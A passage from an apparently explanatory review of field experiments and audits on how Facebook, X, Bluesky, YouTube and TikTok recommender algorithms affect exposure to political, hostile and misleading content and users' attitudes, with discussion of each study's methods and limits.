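| Fewer like-minded sources | Slightly down | Down 28% | No significant change in time |
| No reshares | Down nearly 20% | Down 31% | Fewer clicks and reactions |

The experiments didn't all define untrustworthy sources the same way, so the rows are only roughly comparable. But each change clearly affected exposure, and two also led people to use the site less. On Instagram, the chronological feed had smaller effects, raising political content by 5% and untrustworthy content by 22%.

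None of the three changes had a significant effect on political attitudes, including people's positions on issues and affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other. The only clear effect on what people thought or knew was that users without reshares, who saw less than half as much political news, knew less about the news.

These experiments were large enough to detect realistic effects, so their null results are informative. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations (a standard deviation describes how widely people's answers vary) on each of their eight main measures of attitudes. A shift of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the population past about 5% of other people. Seven of the eight estimates were no larger than 0.03 standard deviations.

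Nyhan and colleagues suggest several reasons for the null result. Politics and news each made up only about 7% of what the median user saw, and people get political information from television, friends and elsewhere. Three months is also short compared with the years most participants had already spent on Facebook.

The experiment also recorded how people responded to the posts they saw. With fewer like-minded posts in the feed, people were more likely to click, like, comment on or share each one that remained, and slightly less likely to respond to each post from the other side. These rates could have changed even if nobody's preferences did, because moving like-minded posts down the ranking removes the weakest ones first. Those that remained were probably posts that users would have responded to anyway, while the extra posts from the other side had previously ranked too low to appear.

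### An algorithm that changed during the experiment

Meta changed its algorithm while the experiments were running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the Facebook feed around the election, partly to make unreliable news less visible. Guess and colleagues, who had compared the algorithmic feed with the chronological feed, did not report these changes.

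Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election. That drop could explain much of the apparent advantage of the algorithmic feed. If the emergency measures had removed 24% of untrustworthy content from the algorithmic feed throughout the experiment and none from the chronological feed, then without the measures the chronological feed would have had about 28% more untrustworthy content than the algorithmic one, instead of 69% more.

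That correction is probably too large, because the experiment began in September and most of the emergency measures came in November. Bagchi and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured untrustworthy content differently and that a surge in election rumours could have affected their estimate.

Guess and colleagues agreed in their reply that readers shouldn't apply the results to algorithms outside the study period, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. They stood by their conclusions and pointed to the original paper's warning that a different algorithm might give different results. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. An independent observer of the project recalled that Facebook had announced the measures publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

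The objection is more serious for the finding on misinformation than for the finding on attitudes. People with the chronological feed had a very different experience of Facebook for three months, and their attitudes still matched those of the other group. But that group had an unusually cautious algorithm. An ordinary one might have affected attitudes more, and this experiment couldn't have detected that. Simulations that don't state their baseline have the same problem, except that in this experiment the baseline changed partway through.

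Researchers also disagree about how much control Meta had. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, reject the charge that the academics let Meta control how they coded their variables. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* argues that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings harder to replicate. Nyhan and colleagues used Facebook's classifier to determine who counted as like-minded. If it misclassified many people, the real reduction in like-minded content would have been smaller than reported.

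### Switching the algorithm on

The chronological-feed experiment removed the algorithm for people who were already using it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when people start using an algorithmic feed.

In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between two feeds. One showed posts from the accounts they followed in chronological order. The other, the default, used an algorithm to rank posts and added some from accounts they didn't follow. Gauthier and colleagues recruited US users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each of them to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the algorithmic one.

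Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed ended up with more conservative views. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological feed made no detectable difference to these views. Neither switch affected a combined measure of party allegiance and affective polarization.

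The averages for all four groups show the pattern more clearly:

| Feed before | Feed during the study | Prioritised issues important to Republicans | Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
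| Algorithmic | Chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

Three of the groups look much alike, and only the group that used the chronological feed both before and during the study differs. We would expect this if the algorithm changes people's views within weeks and the change then lasts. The table can't prove it, though, because people chose which feed they used before the study, and those who chose differently may already have had different views.

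### How an effect could outlast the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the lasting effect to the accounts people follow. The algorithm shows a user posts from accounts she doesn't follow, and she starts following some of those accounts. If she then returns to the chronological feed, she still sees their posts.

Suppose a user follows 40 accounts that all post equally often, and six of them are conservative. Her chronological feed is then 15% conservative. If the algorithm leads her to follow another five conservative accounts, the share rises to 11/45, or 24%, and stays there after she switches the algorithm off.

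Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to record what people's chronological feeds would contain at the end of the study. Among people who started on the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed was nine percentage points higher for those assigned to the algorithm, an increase of 60%. The 95% interval was wide, from 2.6 to 15.5 points, because only 599 people in the whole study ran the extension at the end. The people assigned to the algorithm also followed more conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on which accounts people followed.

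According to this explanation, the lasting change is in which posts the user sees. She still follows accounts that past recommendations led her to, much as the simulated shoppers described earlier keep returning to products that a recommender first showed them. Her new opinions may last only because she still sees the posts that support them.

The explanation also fits another result that Gauthier and colleagues cite, in which people who left Facebook altogether in 2018 became less politically polarized. This is only weak support, because leaving removes everything else on Facebook along with the algorithm and the followed accounts.

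Gauthier and colleagues inferred that the effect lasts by comparing people who started using the algorithm with people who stopped, but no one in the experiment did both. PsyPost (2026) quotes one of them, Philine Widmer, as saying that they hadn't expected the effects to be so one-sided, so they reached their explanation after seeing the result. A direct test would switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people.

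The difference between switching a recommender on and switching it off also matters for interpreting the Facebook results. Suppose a recommender has raised a user's preference for a topic from 0.60 to 0.67, as in the earlier example with a pull back toward her starting taste. If the recommender stops pushing and the pull continues, her preference returns to within 0.01 of 0.60 in 40 rounds. An experiment that switched the recommender off would detect the change. Without the pull, her preference would stay at 0.67, and the same experiment would show no effect, just as it would if the recommender had never affected her.

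A null result from switching an algorithm off rules out an effect that fades quickly, but the algorithm could have had either no effect or a lasting one. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content in their experiment rather than increasing it. They similarly warned that increasing it might polarize people more than reducing it depolarizes them.

### How firm is the result from X?

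The main finding depends on the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed. They had rejected the default, and they were slightly older, more educated and more likely to be white than the other participants. They also used X more often and relied on it more for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on these characteristics and still found the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off. They could not adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control, which might affect both which feed people choose and how they respond to its content.

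The researchers assigned people in the smaller group to feeds at random, so the comparison within that group still holds. We can learn less from the result about everyone else, because most X users had never opted out of the algorithm and the experiment can't show what happened when they first started using it.

Many of the people who had opted out had probably used the algorithm earlier, since Twitter introduced it in 2016 and it was the default in 2023. If its effects last, some of the change in their views should have happened before the study, so the experiment should have measured a smaller change. Earlier use may have mattered less because the algorithm had since changed, or because some of the questions were about recent events, such as the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. An older feed could not have affected people's views on those events.

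The intervals are also wide. Switching the algorithm on raised the share of people who considered the Trump investigations unacceptable by 5.5 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 10.2. The interval for the overall index includes effects ranging from a third of the estimate to nearly twice the estimate.

The null result for switching off is more precise because that group was three times as large. The estimate was 0.017 standard deviations in the conservative direction, and its p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.06. A full reversal would have been −0.12, but the interval excludes any reversal larger than about 0.03 standard deviations.

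The researchers asked about policy and current events only after the seven weeks, so they couldn't check whether the two halves of the smaller group had held the same views at the start. Random assignment makes a large difference unlikely, and the intervals allow for chance, but a starting measurement would have made the estimate more precise. They did measure party allegiance and affective polarization beforehand, and these were the attitudes that didn't change.

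Compliance and dropout seem to be smaller problems. About 85% of participants reported sticking to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and the extension confirmed this for 89% of those who ran it. People who ignored their assignment would usually make the two groups look more alike, which would tend to hide an effect. About 18% of people who completed the first survey did not complete the second. This rate was nearly the same for both feeds, but slightly higher among people who had to change feeds. Gauthier and colleagues recalculated the effects under extreme assumptions about who had left, a method called Lee bounds, and concluded that dropout did not explain their results.

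It is harder to tell why the algorithm changed people's views. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one. The share of posts from news organisations changed much more, falling from 26.7% to 11.3%, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. People may have become more conservative because they saw more conservative posts, because they saw less news, or for both reasons.

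Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argues that X's algorithm promotes whatever gets the most engagement, which in this setting happened to be conservative content. With different users or a different supply of posts, the same kind of ranking could move opinion the other way.

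### Moving hostile posts up or down

The experiments on Facebook and X changed many features of a feed at once. A more targeted change did shift affective polarization. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds as they loaded. *Science* published the work in 2025 under a different title.

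A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of the average participant's feed. After three days with no changes, one experiment moved hostile posts down for a week, while another moved extra hostile posts up. Each experiment had its own control group, and 1,256 people completed the study in the summer of 2024.

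Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts raised their ratings by 2.1 degrees compared with the control group (95% interval, 0.15 to 4.06), and seeing more lowered them by 2.5 degrees (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, but surveys inside the feed showed similar effects, and most participants hadn't noticed any change to their feeds.

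The two effects were about the same size, although one group saw 91% fewer hostile posts and the other saw only 23% more. If feelings changed in proportion to exposure, as they do under the simplest update rules, the first effect should have been about four times the second. The intervals are too wide to exclude that ratio, since effects of 2.8 and 0.7 degrees, for example, would fit both.

These results are compatible with the one-sided effect that Gauthier and colleagues found. Piccardi and colleagues started with people who were already using the algorithmic feed and changed which posts it showed them. This removed hostile posts even from accounts those people already followed, whereas switching to a chronological feed leaves such posts in place.

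The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so it can't show how long the warmer or colder feelings lasted. Anger and sadness changed while people were using the feed, but the difference had disappeared by the final survey, so the effect of hostile posts on mood can evidently be brief.

An earlier field experiment by George Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Mateusz Stalinski and two colleagues hid toxic posts from people's feeds for six weeks. Its main result was that toxic content makes people engage more. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how often people visited X, liked posts or reshared them, but their experiment lasted only a week and could have missed a small effect.

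### Six months on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the longest of these experiments, tested whether such effects persist under continuous exposure. It changed people's Facebook, X and Reddit feeds on desktop computers from September 2024 to February 2025. The 9,386 participants were assigned to their usual feeds or to one of five new rankings. Two rankings favoured constructive posts, and one of these also moved hostile posts down. A third added news from reliable outlets. The other two replaced political posts, one with posts likely to appeal to both parties and the other with posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties.

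Taken together, the new rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Two rankings had significant effects individually, each about 0.04 standard deviations. One added news, and the other promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones. The new rankings had no detectable effect on support for political violence, empathy for the other side or knowledge of the news. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They spent less time on Facebook and Reddit and more on X, but each change was under half a minute a day.

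This result is less certain than the sample size suggests. Polarization was one of ten main outcomes, which increases the risk that at least one would appear statistically significant by chance. The final survey received only 3,739 responses, from at most 40% of the sample, though Stray and colleagues report that participants who dropped out did not differ significantly from those who stayed. The researchers also couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so the same rankings might have a larger effect if a platform adopted them.

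Nyhan and colleagues calculated that their sample could detect an effect of 0.019 standard deviations on affective polarization, so an effect of 0.027, though small, would probably have shown up in their experiment. This suggests that reducing like-minded content affects polarization less than the rankings that Stray and colleagues tested.

*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes another recent trial, in which William Brady and colleagues measured what people on Bluesky believe about one another. Bluesky is a social network where users can choose their own feed algorithms. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 Democrats and Republicans used a feed ranked by engagement, a chronological feed, or a new feed that gave less weight to politically extreme users. Northwestern University (2026) reports that engagement ranking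 amplified toxic and morally charged political posts, and that the new feed reduced this amplification without making people enjoy the platform less.

Brady and colleagues argue that engagement ranking also distorts users' sense of what is normal in political discussion and makes them think that the two parties dislike each other more than they do. A person can come to believe that the other party hates her without changing her own policy views, so a survey of those views alone would miss this effect.

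### Which simulated claims can these results test?

These experiments are most relevant to simulations in which a feed changes people's opinions. Stray and colleagues cite simulations as part of the earlier evidence that changing the ranking could reduce polarization. Their own trial and that of Piccardi and colleagues support the direction of this effect for rankings designed to reduce polarization, but not for a plain chronological feed.

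Across the experiments that measured attitudes on a common scale, the largest average effect was 0.12 standard deviations, and the upper end of its interval was 0.21. A simulation in which a few months of different ranking moves average political opinion by half a standard deviation would be hard to reconcile with these results, at least for adults who have used the platform for years. New users could respond more strongly, but the experiments offered few chances to test this.

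One week of fewer hostile posts made people about two degrees warmer toward the other party, while up to six months of the new rankings narrowed the gap between the parties by 1.5 degrees. Under an update rule that added the same amount every week, the effect after six months would have been far larger. The comparison is loose, because the rankings differed and Piccardi and colleagues asked participants to use X only on the web, where the extension worked. Still, the results fit better with a rule under which opinions soon settle than with one under which they keep moving.

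The results are much less useful for testing simulations of content preferences, such as those of Jiang and colleagues or Carroll and colleagues. Someone might become more critical of Ukraine's president but still want the same mix of football, jokes and politics in her feed. None of the experiments later offered both groups the same set of posts to see which they would choose. Even the additional conservative accounts that people followed on X don't show that their preferences changed, because the algorithm had shown them accounts that the other group may never have seen.

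The baseline also differs from the random recommender that Carroll and colleagues used. A chronological feed shows only posts from accounts that the user has chosen to follow, including any she discovered through the algorithm, so a comparison with it can miss part of the algorithm's influence.

To reproduce the experiment on X, a simulation would need to give each user a list of followed accounts that grows while she uses the algorithm and stays in place when she stops. Researchers could then switch the algorithm on for seven weeks, switch it off, and measure how long users' opinions take to return to where they started. They would have to run the same sequence with real people to check the result.

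## What do automated accounts find on YouTube and TikTok?

The experiments on social media feeds needed hundreds or thousands of volunteers, and those run by the 2020 election team also needed Meta's cooperation. Researchers who have neither can open their own accounts and have a script operate them. With these automated accounts, often called sock puppets, researchers choose every action the user takes and record what the platform's real recommender shows.

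### How an audit works

Researchers create accounts that are as alike as possible, then play videos on a chosen subject on each one to give the recommender a history. A script then controls which recommended videos each account plays, how long it plays them and whether it likes them, while another program records what the platform recommends. The researchers can then compare the feeds of accounts with different histories.

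An audit like this tests only half of the loop in a drift simulation. It uses the real recommender, including its response to each pick, which no simulation can match. But a script stands in for the user. It is a choice model, usually a very simple one, with no update rule. An account trained on football will keep playing football for as long as the script runs. An audit can therefore measure changes in exposure but not preference drift, because the accounts have no preferences to change.

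Most audits also compare differently trained accounts under one recommender, so they can't measure its effect against an alternative.

### Twenty recommendations in a row on YouTube

Critics had accused YouTube of leading viewers down "rabbit holes" of increasingly extreme videos. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 100,000 automated browsers. Each browser played 30 seconds each of 100 political videos from one of five categories, from very left to very right. It then opened a randomly chosen political video and followed the "up next" recommendation 20 times in a row.

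To score a video, the researchers looked at who had shared it on Twitter. If those people followed $R$ well-known accounts on the right and $L$ on the left, the video's slant was

$$\frac{R-L}{R+L},$$

so 30 on the right and 10 on the left would give +0.5.

YouTube's home page reflected the training. The top recommendation was a very-right video for 65.5% of the browsers trained on very-right videos and a very-left video for 58.0% of those trained on very-left videos.

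The trail of up-next videos showed much less movement. The average slant of the very-right videos that very-right browsers reached rose from +0.77 to +0.79, and that of the very-left videos that very-left browsers reached went from −0.75 to −0.79. Haroon and colleagues call these changes small. The averages leave out every video from outside the browser's own category, so they can't show whether the recommendations as a whole became more extreme.

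The study also reports that, for the very-right browsers, very-right videos were 37% more common at the twentieth recommendation than among the random starting videos. At the first recommendation, they were about 70% more common. If a fifth of the starting videos were very right, the share rose from 20% to 34% in one step, then fell to about 27% by the twentieth. This looks more like an initial response to the browser's history that partly wore off than a steady increase.

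The clearest increase was in recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic. Their share rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, then declined. About 36% of browsers saw at least one of these recommendations, close to the one third expected from a constant 2% chance at each of 20 steps. The list was broad, with categories for socialists and religious conservatives as well as QAnon.

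An earlier version of the study, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), used the same number of browsers and videos but reached a stronger conclusion. It reported that YouTube directed users to "increasingly radical content", based on shifts of 0.05 and 0.06 on the two-point scale. In the published version, the shifts were 0.02 and 0.04, and the researchers no longer considered the increase in extremity meaningful.

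Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2022) used a similar rule with real people's accounts (*Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias*). In autumn 2020, 527 YouTube users installed a browser plug-in and opened an assigned video. Each then clicked the recommendation in the same position 20 times, for example always the third (Brookings, *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*). The accounts therefore had real histories, but the participants followed a fixed rule instead of choosing videos themselves.

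Liberals and conservatives received slightly different recommendations by the end, and everyone's recommendations moved somewhat to the right. Only 14 of the 527 ended up in what the researchers counted as a rabbit hole, a narrow set of recommendations further to one side than 95% of all recommendations in the study. The rightward movement was larger than the gap between liberals and conservatives, but it may have come from YouTube's library rather than its algorithm. If most political videos on the site lean right, a recommender with no political tendency will still recommend more right-leaning videos than left-leaning ones.

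The final version of *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2026) also revised the study's main result. Some of the 1,639 participants followed a fixed rule for choosing videos, while others clicked whatever interested them. Republicans received more conservative recommendations than other users when they chose for themselves, but not when they followed the fixed rule.

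They also found that recommendations depended mostly on the video currently playing, and that the influence of earlier videos faded quickly. This could explain why the very-right browsers' recommendations became less one-sided after the first step.

Both teams found some lean to the right, but not every study of YouTube has. *YouTube's recommendation system exhibits left-leaning bias, new study suggests* (Dolan, 2023) describes research in which the algorithm moved users away from extreme right-wing videos faster than from extreme left-wing ones.

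Hardly anyone uses YouTube the way bots with fixed rules do, and a better measure of slant can't fix that problem. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that their results show what would happen if people always followed the recommendations. Other researchers have since paired bots with real users' histories to see how much this difference matters.

### Cookery, politics and a flat earth on TikTok

TikTok's main feed, the For You page, plays one short video after another, so an automated account has to either watch or skip each one. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) used a language model, GPT-4.1, to make that decision. They created 68 accounts that appeared to be in the United States, and ran 64 in September 2025 and the other four in January 2026.

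Each account had an assigned topic (the flat-earth theory, vaccination, climate change or US politics) and a side, such as for or against vaccination. The script searched for the topic, played 25 videos that took the account's side, and liked and bookmarked them. After waiting a day, it spent up to an hour a day on the For You page for 15 days, or nine days for the January accounts.

For each recommended video, the language model received the description and a transcript, and classified the video's topic and side. If both matched, the script played the whole video, liked it and bookmarked it. The September accounts did the same with any cooking video, as a neutral comparison. The script skipped everything else after a second or two. On a test set of 350 videos, the model identified the topic correctly at least 95% of the time and the side at least 90%.

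Half of the September accounts had also played 25 cookery videos during training. Videos matching their interests quickly rose to about 70% of the feed, but nearly all were about cookery. Even the political accounts received few political videos. After three days, the researchers trained the accounts on another 25 videos about their assigned topic, but this made almost no difference.

The other half trained only on their assigned topic, and here the topics had very different results:

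| Topic (eight accounts each) | Uses of the topic's top ten hashtags | Videos on the topic in 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.2 million | 6 |
| Vaccination | 22.3 million | 126 |
| Flat earth | 0.6 million | 735 |
| US politics | 31.1 million | 5,117 |

An appendix to the paper gives lower totals, such as 3,010 for politics, but the topics come in the same order. Politics became the largest part of the political accounts' feeds after the first day and remained so, while cookery stayed at about a quarter. Flat-earth videos increased at first, but after about five days their share fell as cookery's grew. Climate change hardly appeared.

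Popularity can't fully explain these differences. Vaccination hashtags were over two-thirds as common as political ones, yet the accounts received about 40 times as many political videos. TikTok may restrict some subjects, and the researchers found it often blocked searches about climate change. But it didn't keep all misinformation out of the feeds. Accounts trained on videos debunking the flat earth received only about eight of the 735 flat-earth videos, so nearly all the rest must have gone to the accounts posing as believers. Most of those videos supported the theory.

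The script also favoured cookery, because it liked every cookery video but, on other topics, only videos that took the account's side. Suppose a feed contained ten cookery videos and ten about vaccines, five on each side. The account would like all ten cookery videos but only five of the vaccine videos, so a recommender that treated the two subjects identically would still learn to show more cookery. A real vaccine sceptic with no interest in cooking would have skipped the recipes. Politics kept its share despite the same disadvantage, so that result is stronger evidence about the recommender than the decline of the other topics.

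Accounts trained on one side of US politics mostly kept receiving videos from that side, with no trend toward either party. The four January accounts had trained equally on both sides and liked videos from both. Their political recommendations mostly leaned left, and the left-leaning share rose from roughly 85% to 90% (about −0.7 to −0.8 on a scale where −1 means every video leans left). With four accounts and nine days of data, this change could easily reflect that month's news, as the researchers suggest.

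Pecher and colleagues call all of these changes "personalisation drift", which they define as a gradual change in the proportion of certain videos in a user's feed. This describes a change in exposure, not preferences. The flat-earth accounts' assigned interests stayed the same throughout, even though their feeds were full of recipes on the last day.

### Telling TikTok to stop

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, studied whether people can undo the effect of their viewing on their TikTok feeds. Their method comes close to a simulation's ability to rerun the same user. They recorded the data that TikTok's mobile app sent about one account's viewing, then sent the same data to TikTok on behalf of new accounts. In a test, four of these clones were shown about as much cookery content as the original, and far more than accounts with no history. The researchers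 could then make the clones behave differently and attribute any consistent difference in their feeds to that behaviour.

The topics were cooking, fitness and sports betting. An account played 25 videos on one topic from the search page, then went through 200 videos on the For You page, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. The chosen topic made up 44.5% of these 200 videos when it was cooking or sports betting, and 38% when it was fitness. In the feed of an account that skipped every video, 8.5% of videos were about cooking, 1.5% about fitness and 1.5% about sports betting.

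Clones of the trained account then tried to remove the topic from their feeds over another 200 videos. Some skipped every video. Others watched the videos on the topic and then marked them "Not Interested", an option users can reach only by opening the share menu or holding a finger on the video. In a preliminary test with cooking, the topic made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it and 4.75% for those that marked it "Not Interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from the topic's share of an untrained account's feed.

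In the final stage, some clones stopped rejecting the topic and began watching videos on it again, while others continued as before. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" if the clones that resumed watching received significantly more videos on the topic.

| Number of runs, out of five | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not Interested" worked better than skipping | 3 | 3 | 4 |
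| Relapse after skipping | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Relapse after "Not Interested" | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The experiment can't show whether TikTok had kept a record of the old interest and returned to it, as the word "relapse" suggests, because a new account that started watching cookery would also receive more of it. To test this, the researchers would have needed to compare the relapsed clones with accounts watching the topic for the first time. The numbers after "Not Interested" may be lower only because the button had removed nearly all the videos that a clone could have started watching again.

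The scripts rejected one subject for 200 videos without showing interest in another, whereas a person trying to avoid betting videos might start watching gardening videos and give the recommender another subject to suggest. Kaplan and colleagues say their results don't contradict users who complain that the button does nothing, since a reduction can be statistically clear and still be smaller than the user wanted.

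### Repeating an audit three years later

Platforms change their algorithms constantly, so an audit may be out of date by the time it is published. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to repeat earlier audits, mainly one from 2022 and one from 2024, of how TikTok responds to watching, liking and following. The work took about nine person-months. One team's published code lacked essential parts, and the other's was no longer available. TikTok had also changed its web pages, and by then about one item in four was an advertisement and one in 20 was a live stream.

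TikTok banned five of the accounts during the audit and another 15 afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers had to drop the country from the audit.

The earlier studies found that following a creator affected the feed most, and that watching more than 75% of a video made little further difference. In early 2025, Mosnar and colleagues found that watching had the strongest effect, especially when an account played a video four times. TikTok may have changed its algorithm, but the results could also differ because the earlier scripts sometimes played the videos of interest for less time than the others.

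After the audit, the researchers found a more serious problem. They used European data protection law to request the data TikTok held on their accounts. TikTok had recorded almost everything the accounts watched, but for most of them it had no record of their likes and follows. The same thing happened with ordinary accounts used only through the website, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected. In many of the tests of liking and following, the recommender may therefore have had no likes or follows to respond to.

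This makes it doubtful that watching has a stronger effect than liking or following. That ranking was based partly on how much the hashtags in a trained account's feed overlapped with those in an untrained account's feed. Watching selected videos for longer reduced the overlap by one or two percentage points. Liking random videos raised it by nine points, even though TikTok had probably not recorded most of the likes. Since a nine-point change can follow an action that probably had no effect, a change of one or two points is weak evidence that watching had one. The share of videos with the chosen hashtags rose steadily for accounts that watched them longer, so watch time probably matters, but the audit can't show how its effect compares with those of liking and following.

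The choice of measure also affected how much a user's country seemed to matter. When Mosnar and colleagues calculated the proportion of hashtags that videos shared, accounts in different countries usually had about a tenth as much in common as accounts within the United States. When they instead counted two videos as similar if any hashtag matched even partly, as "cat" does with "cutecat", similarity was about 65% between countries and 80–90% within the United States.

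The missing likes may affect the newer audit too, since Pecher and colleagues also used TikTok's website. Their accounts watched every video they liked, so the recommender still had a signal, but it may have responded to watch time alone. Kaplan and colleagues avoided the problem by using the mobile app.

These results suggest that basing a simulated recommender on a single audit is risky. A simulation based on the 2022 findings would have responded more to follows than to watch time. By 2025, its designer would have had reason to give watch time more weight than follows, without knowing whether TikTok had changed or the original measurement had been wrong.

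## What changes when real viewers do the choosing?

Automated accounts follow YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. Researchers have recorded what real viewers watched and how they reached those videos to find out what people do.

### How people reached extreme videos

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2021) used the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019 for *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*. On average, the share of people's viewing that went to far-right videos did not rise over the months or within a single session. It should have risen if recommendations were drawing people toward the far right. People who watched radical videos also tended to visit similar sites outside YouTube, which suggests that many of them were already interested in such content.

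The records also show which page someone was on just before opening a video. For far-right videos, and for "anti-woke" videos that oppose progressive politics, that page was outside YouTube 36% to 41% of the time and was another YouTube video 36% to 39% of the time. Many of the viewers who came from another video had probably clicked a recommendation, so recommendations could account for a third of the views. The panel data can't confirm this because they include the pages people opened but not the recommendations on them.

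YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 and said that watch time from recommendations of "borderline" videos then fell by half. Most of the panel's data come from before this change, when critics were complaining most loudly. The later studies can't test the older algorithm.

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) also recorded the recommendations. Between July and December 2020, a browser extension saved the YouTube pages that 1,181 Americans opened. The researchers sorted political channels into mainstream, "alternative" and "extremist". The last two roughly match the anti-woke and far-right groups in the earlier panel.

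Only 6.1% of participants watched anything from an extremist channel, and 15.4% watched anything from an alternative one. In both audiences, a few people did most of the watching. For extremist channels, 0.6% of participants (about seven people) accounted for 80% of the viewing time, though the 95% interval for that share of participants runs up to 4.6%. People who already subscribed to at least one channel of the same type accounted for 85% of views of extremist channels and 93% of views of alternative ones.

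About half of the views of alternative and extremist videos came from outside YouTube, only somewhat more than the roughly 41% for other videos. A clearer difference is that 9.3% of views of extremist videos followed a visit to an alternative social media site, such as Gab or 4chan.

To count "rabbit holes", Chen and colleagues applied four conditions, one after another:

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
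|---|---|---|
| The viewer followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The video came from a more extreme type of channel than the one before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The extension recorded about 1.1 million views, so roughly a hundred of them met all four conditions.

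The last two conditions are strict. Suppose a viewer follows a recommendation to an alternative channel in August, likes it and subscribes. None of the alternative videos that YouTube recommends to her afterwards can count as a rabbit hole, even if she watches hundreds of them. The test is a sensible way to count unsolicited first encounters, but it leaves out their later effects. The experiment on X suggested that these effects could matter, since people who switched off the algorithm kept following accounts they had found through it.

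### Four copies of the same viewer

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) compared panel data on what people chose to watch with an audit of what they would have watched if they had always followed the recommender, given the same viewing history.

For the experiment, they picked 125 sequences of 120 videos that real people had watched, drawn from a newer panel of 87,988 Americans recorded from October 2021 to December 2022. In 32 of the sequences, the person's news viewing was almost all centrist, and in the other 93 it was mostly far right, in varying amounts.

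For each sequence, four automated accounts played the first 60 videos in the same order, so that YouTube had the same history for all of them. They also copied the person's viewing times and pauses, at half the length. The accounts then separated for the next 60 videos:

- One continued with the videos that the real person had watched.
- One always played the first "up next" recommendation.
- One picked at random from the top 30 recommendations in the sidebar.
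- One picked at random from the top 15 on the home page.

The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel. The average score was 0 and the standard deviation was 0.08, and they counted anything above 0.16 as far right. They then calculated

$$\hat{y}^{\text{pref}} = y^{\text{expr}} - y^{\text{alg}},$$

where $y^{\text{expr}}$ is the score of what the real person watched and $y^{\text{alg}}$ is the score of what a rule-following account watched. A positive difference means that the person's own path was further right than the recommended one.

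The difference was positive on average for all three rules, and it grew with the amount of far-right content in the first 60 videos. In the fitted model, if those videos were half far-right and half centrist, the person's own path is about 0.09 further right than the "up next" path, a little over one standard deviation. The two paths were similar for centrist viewers. Another experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

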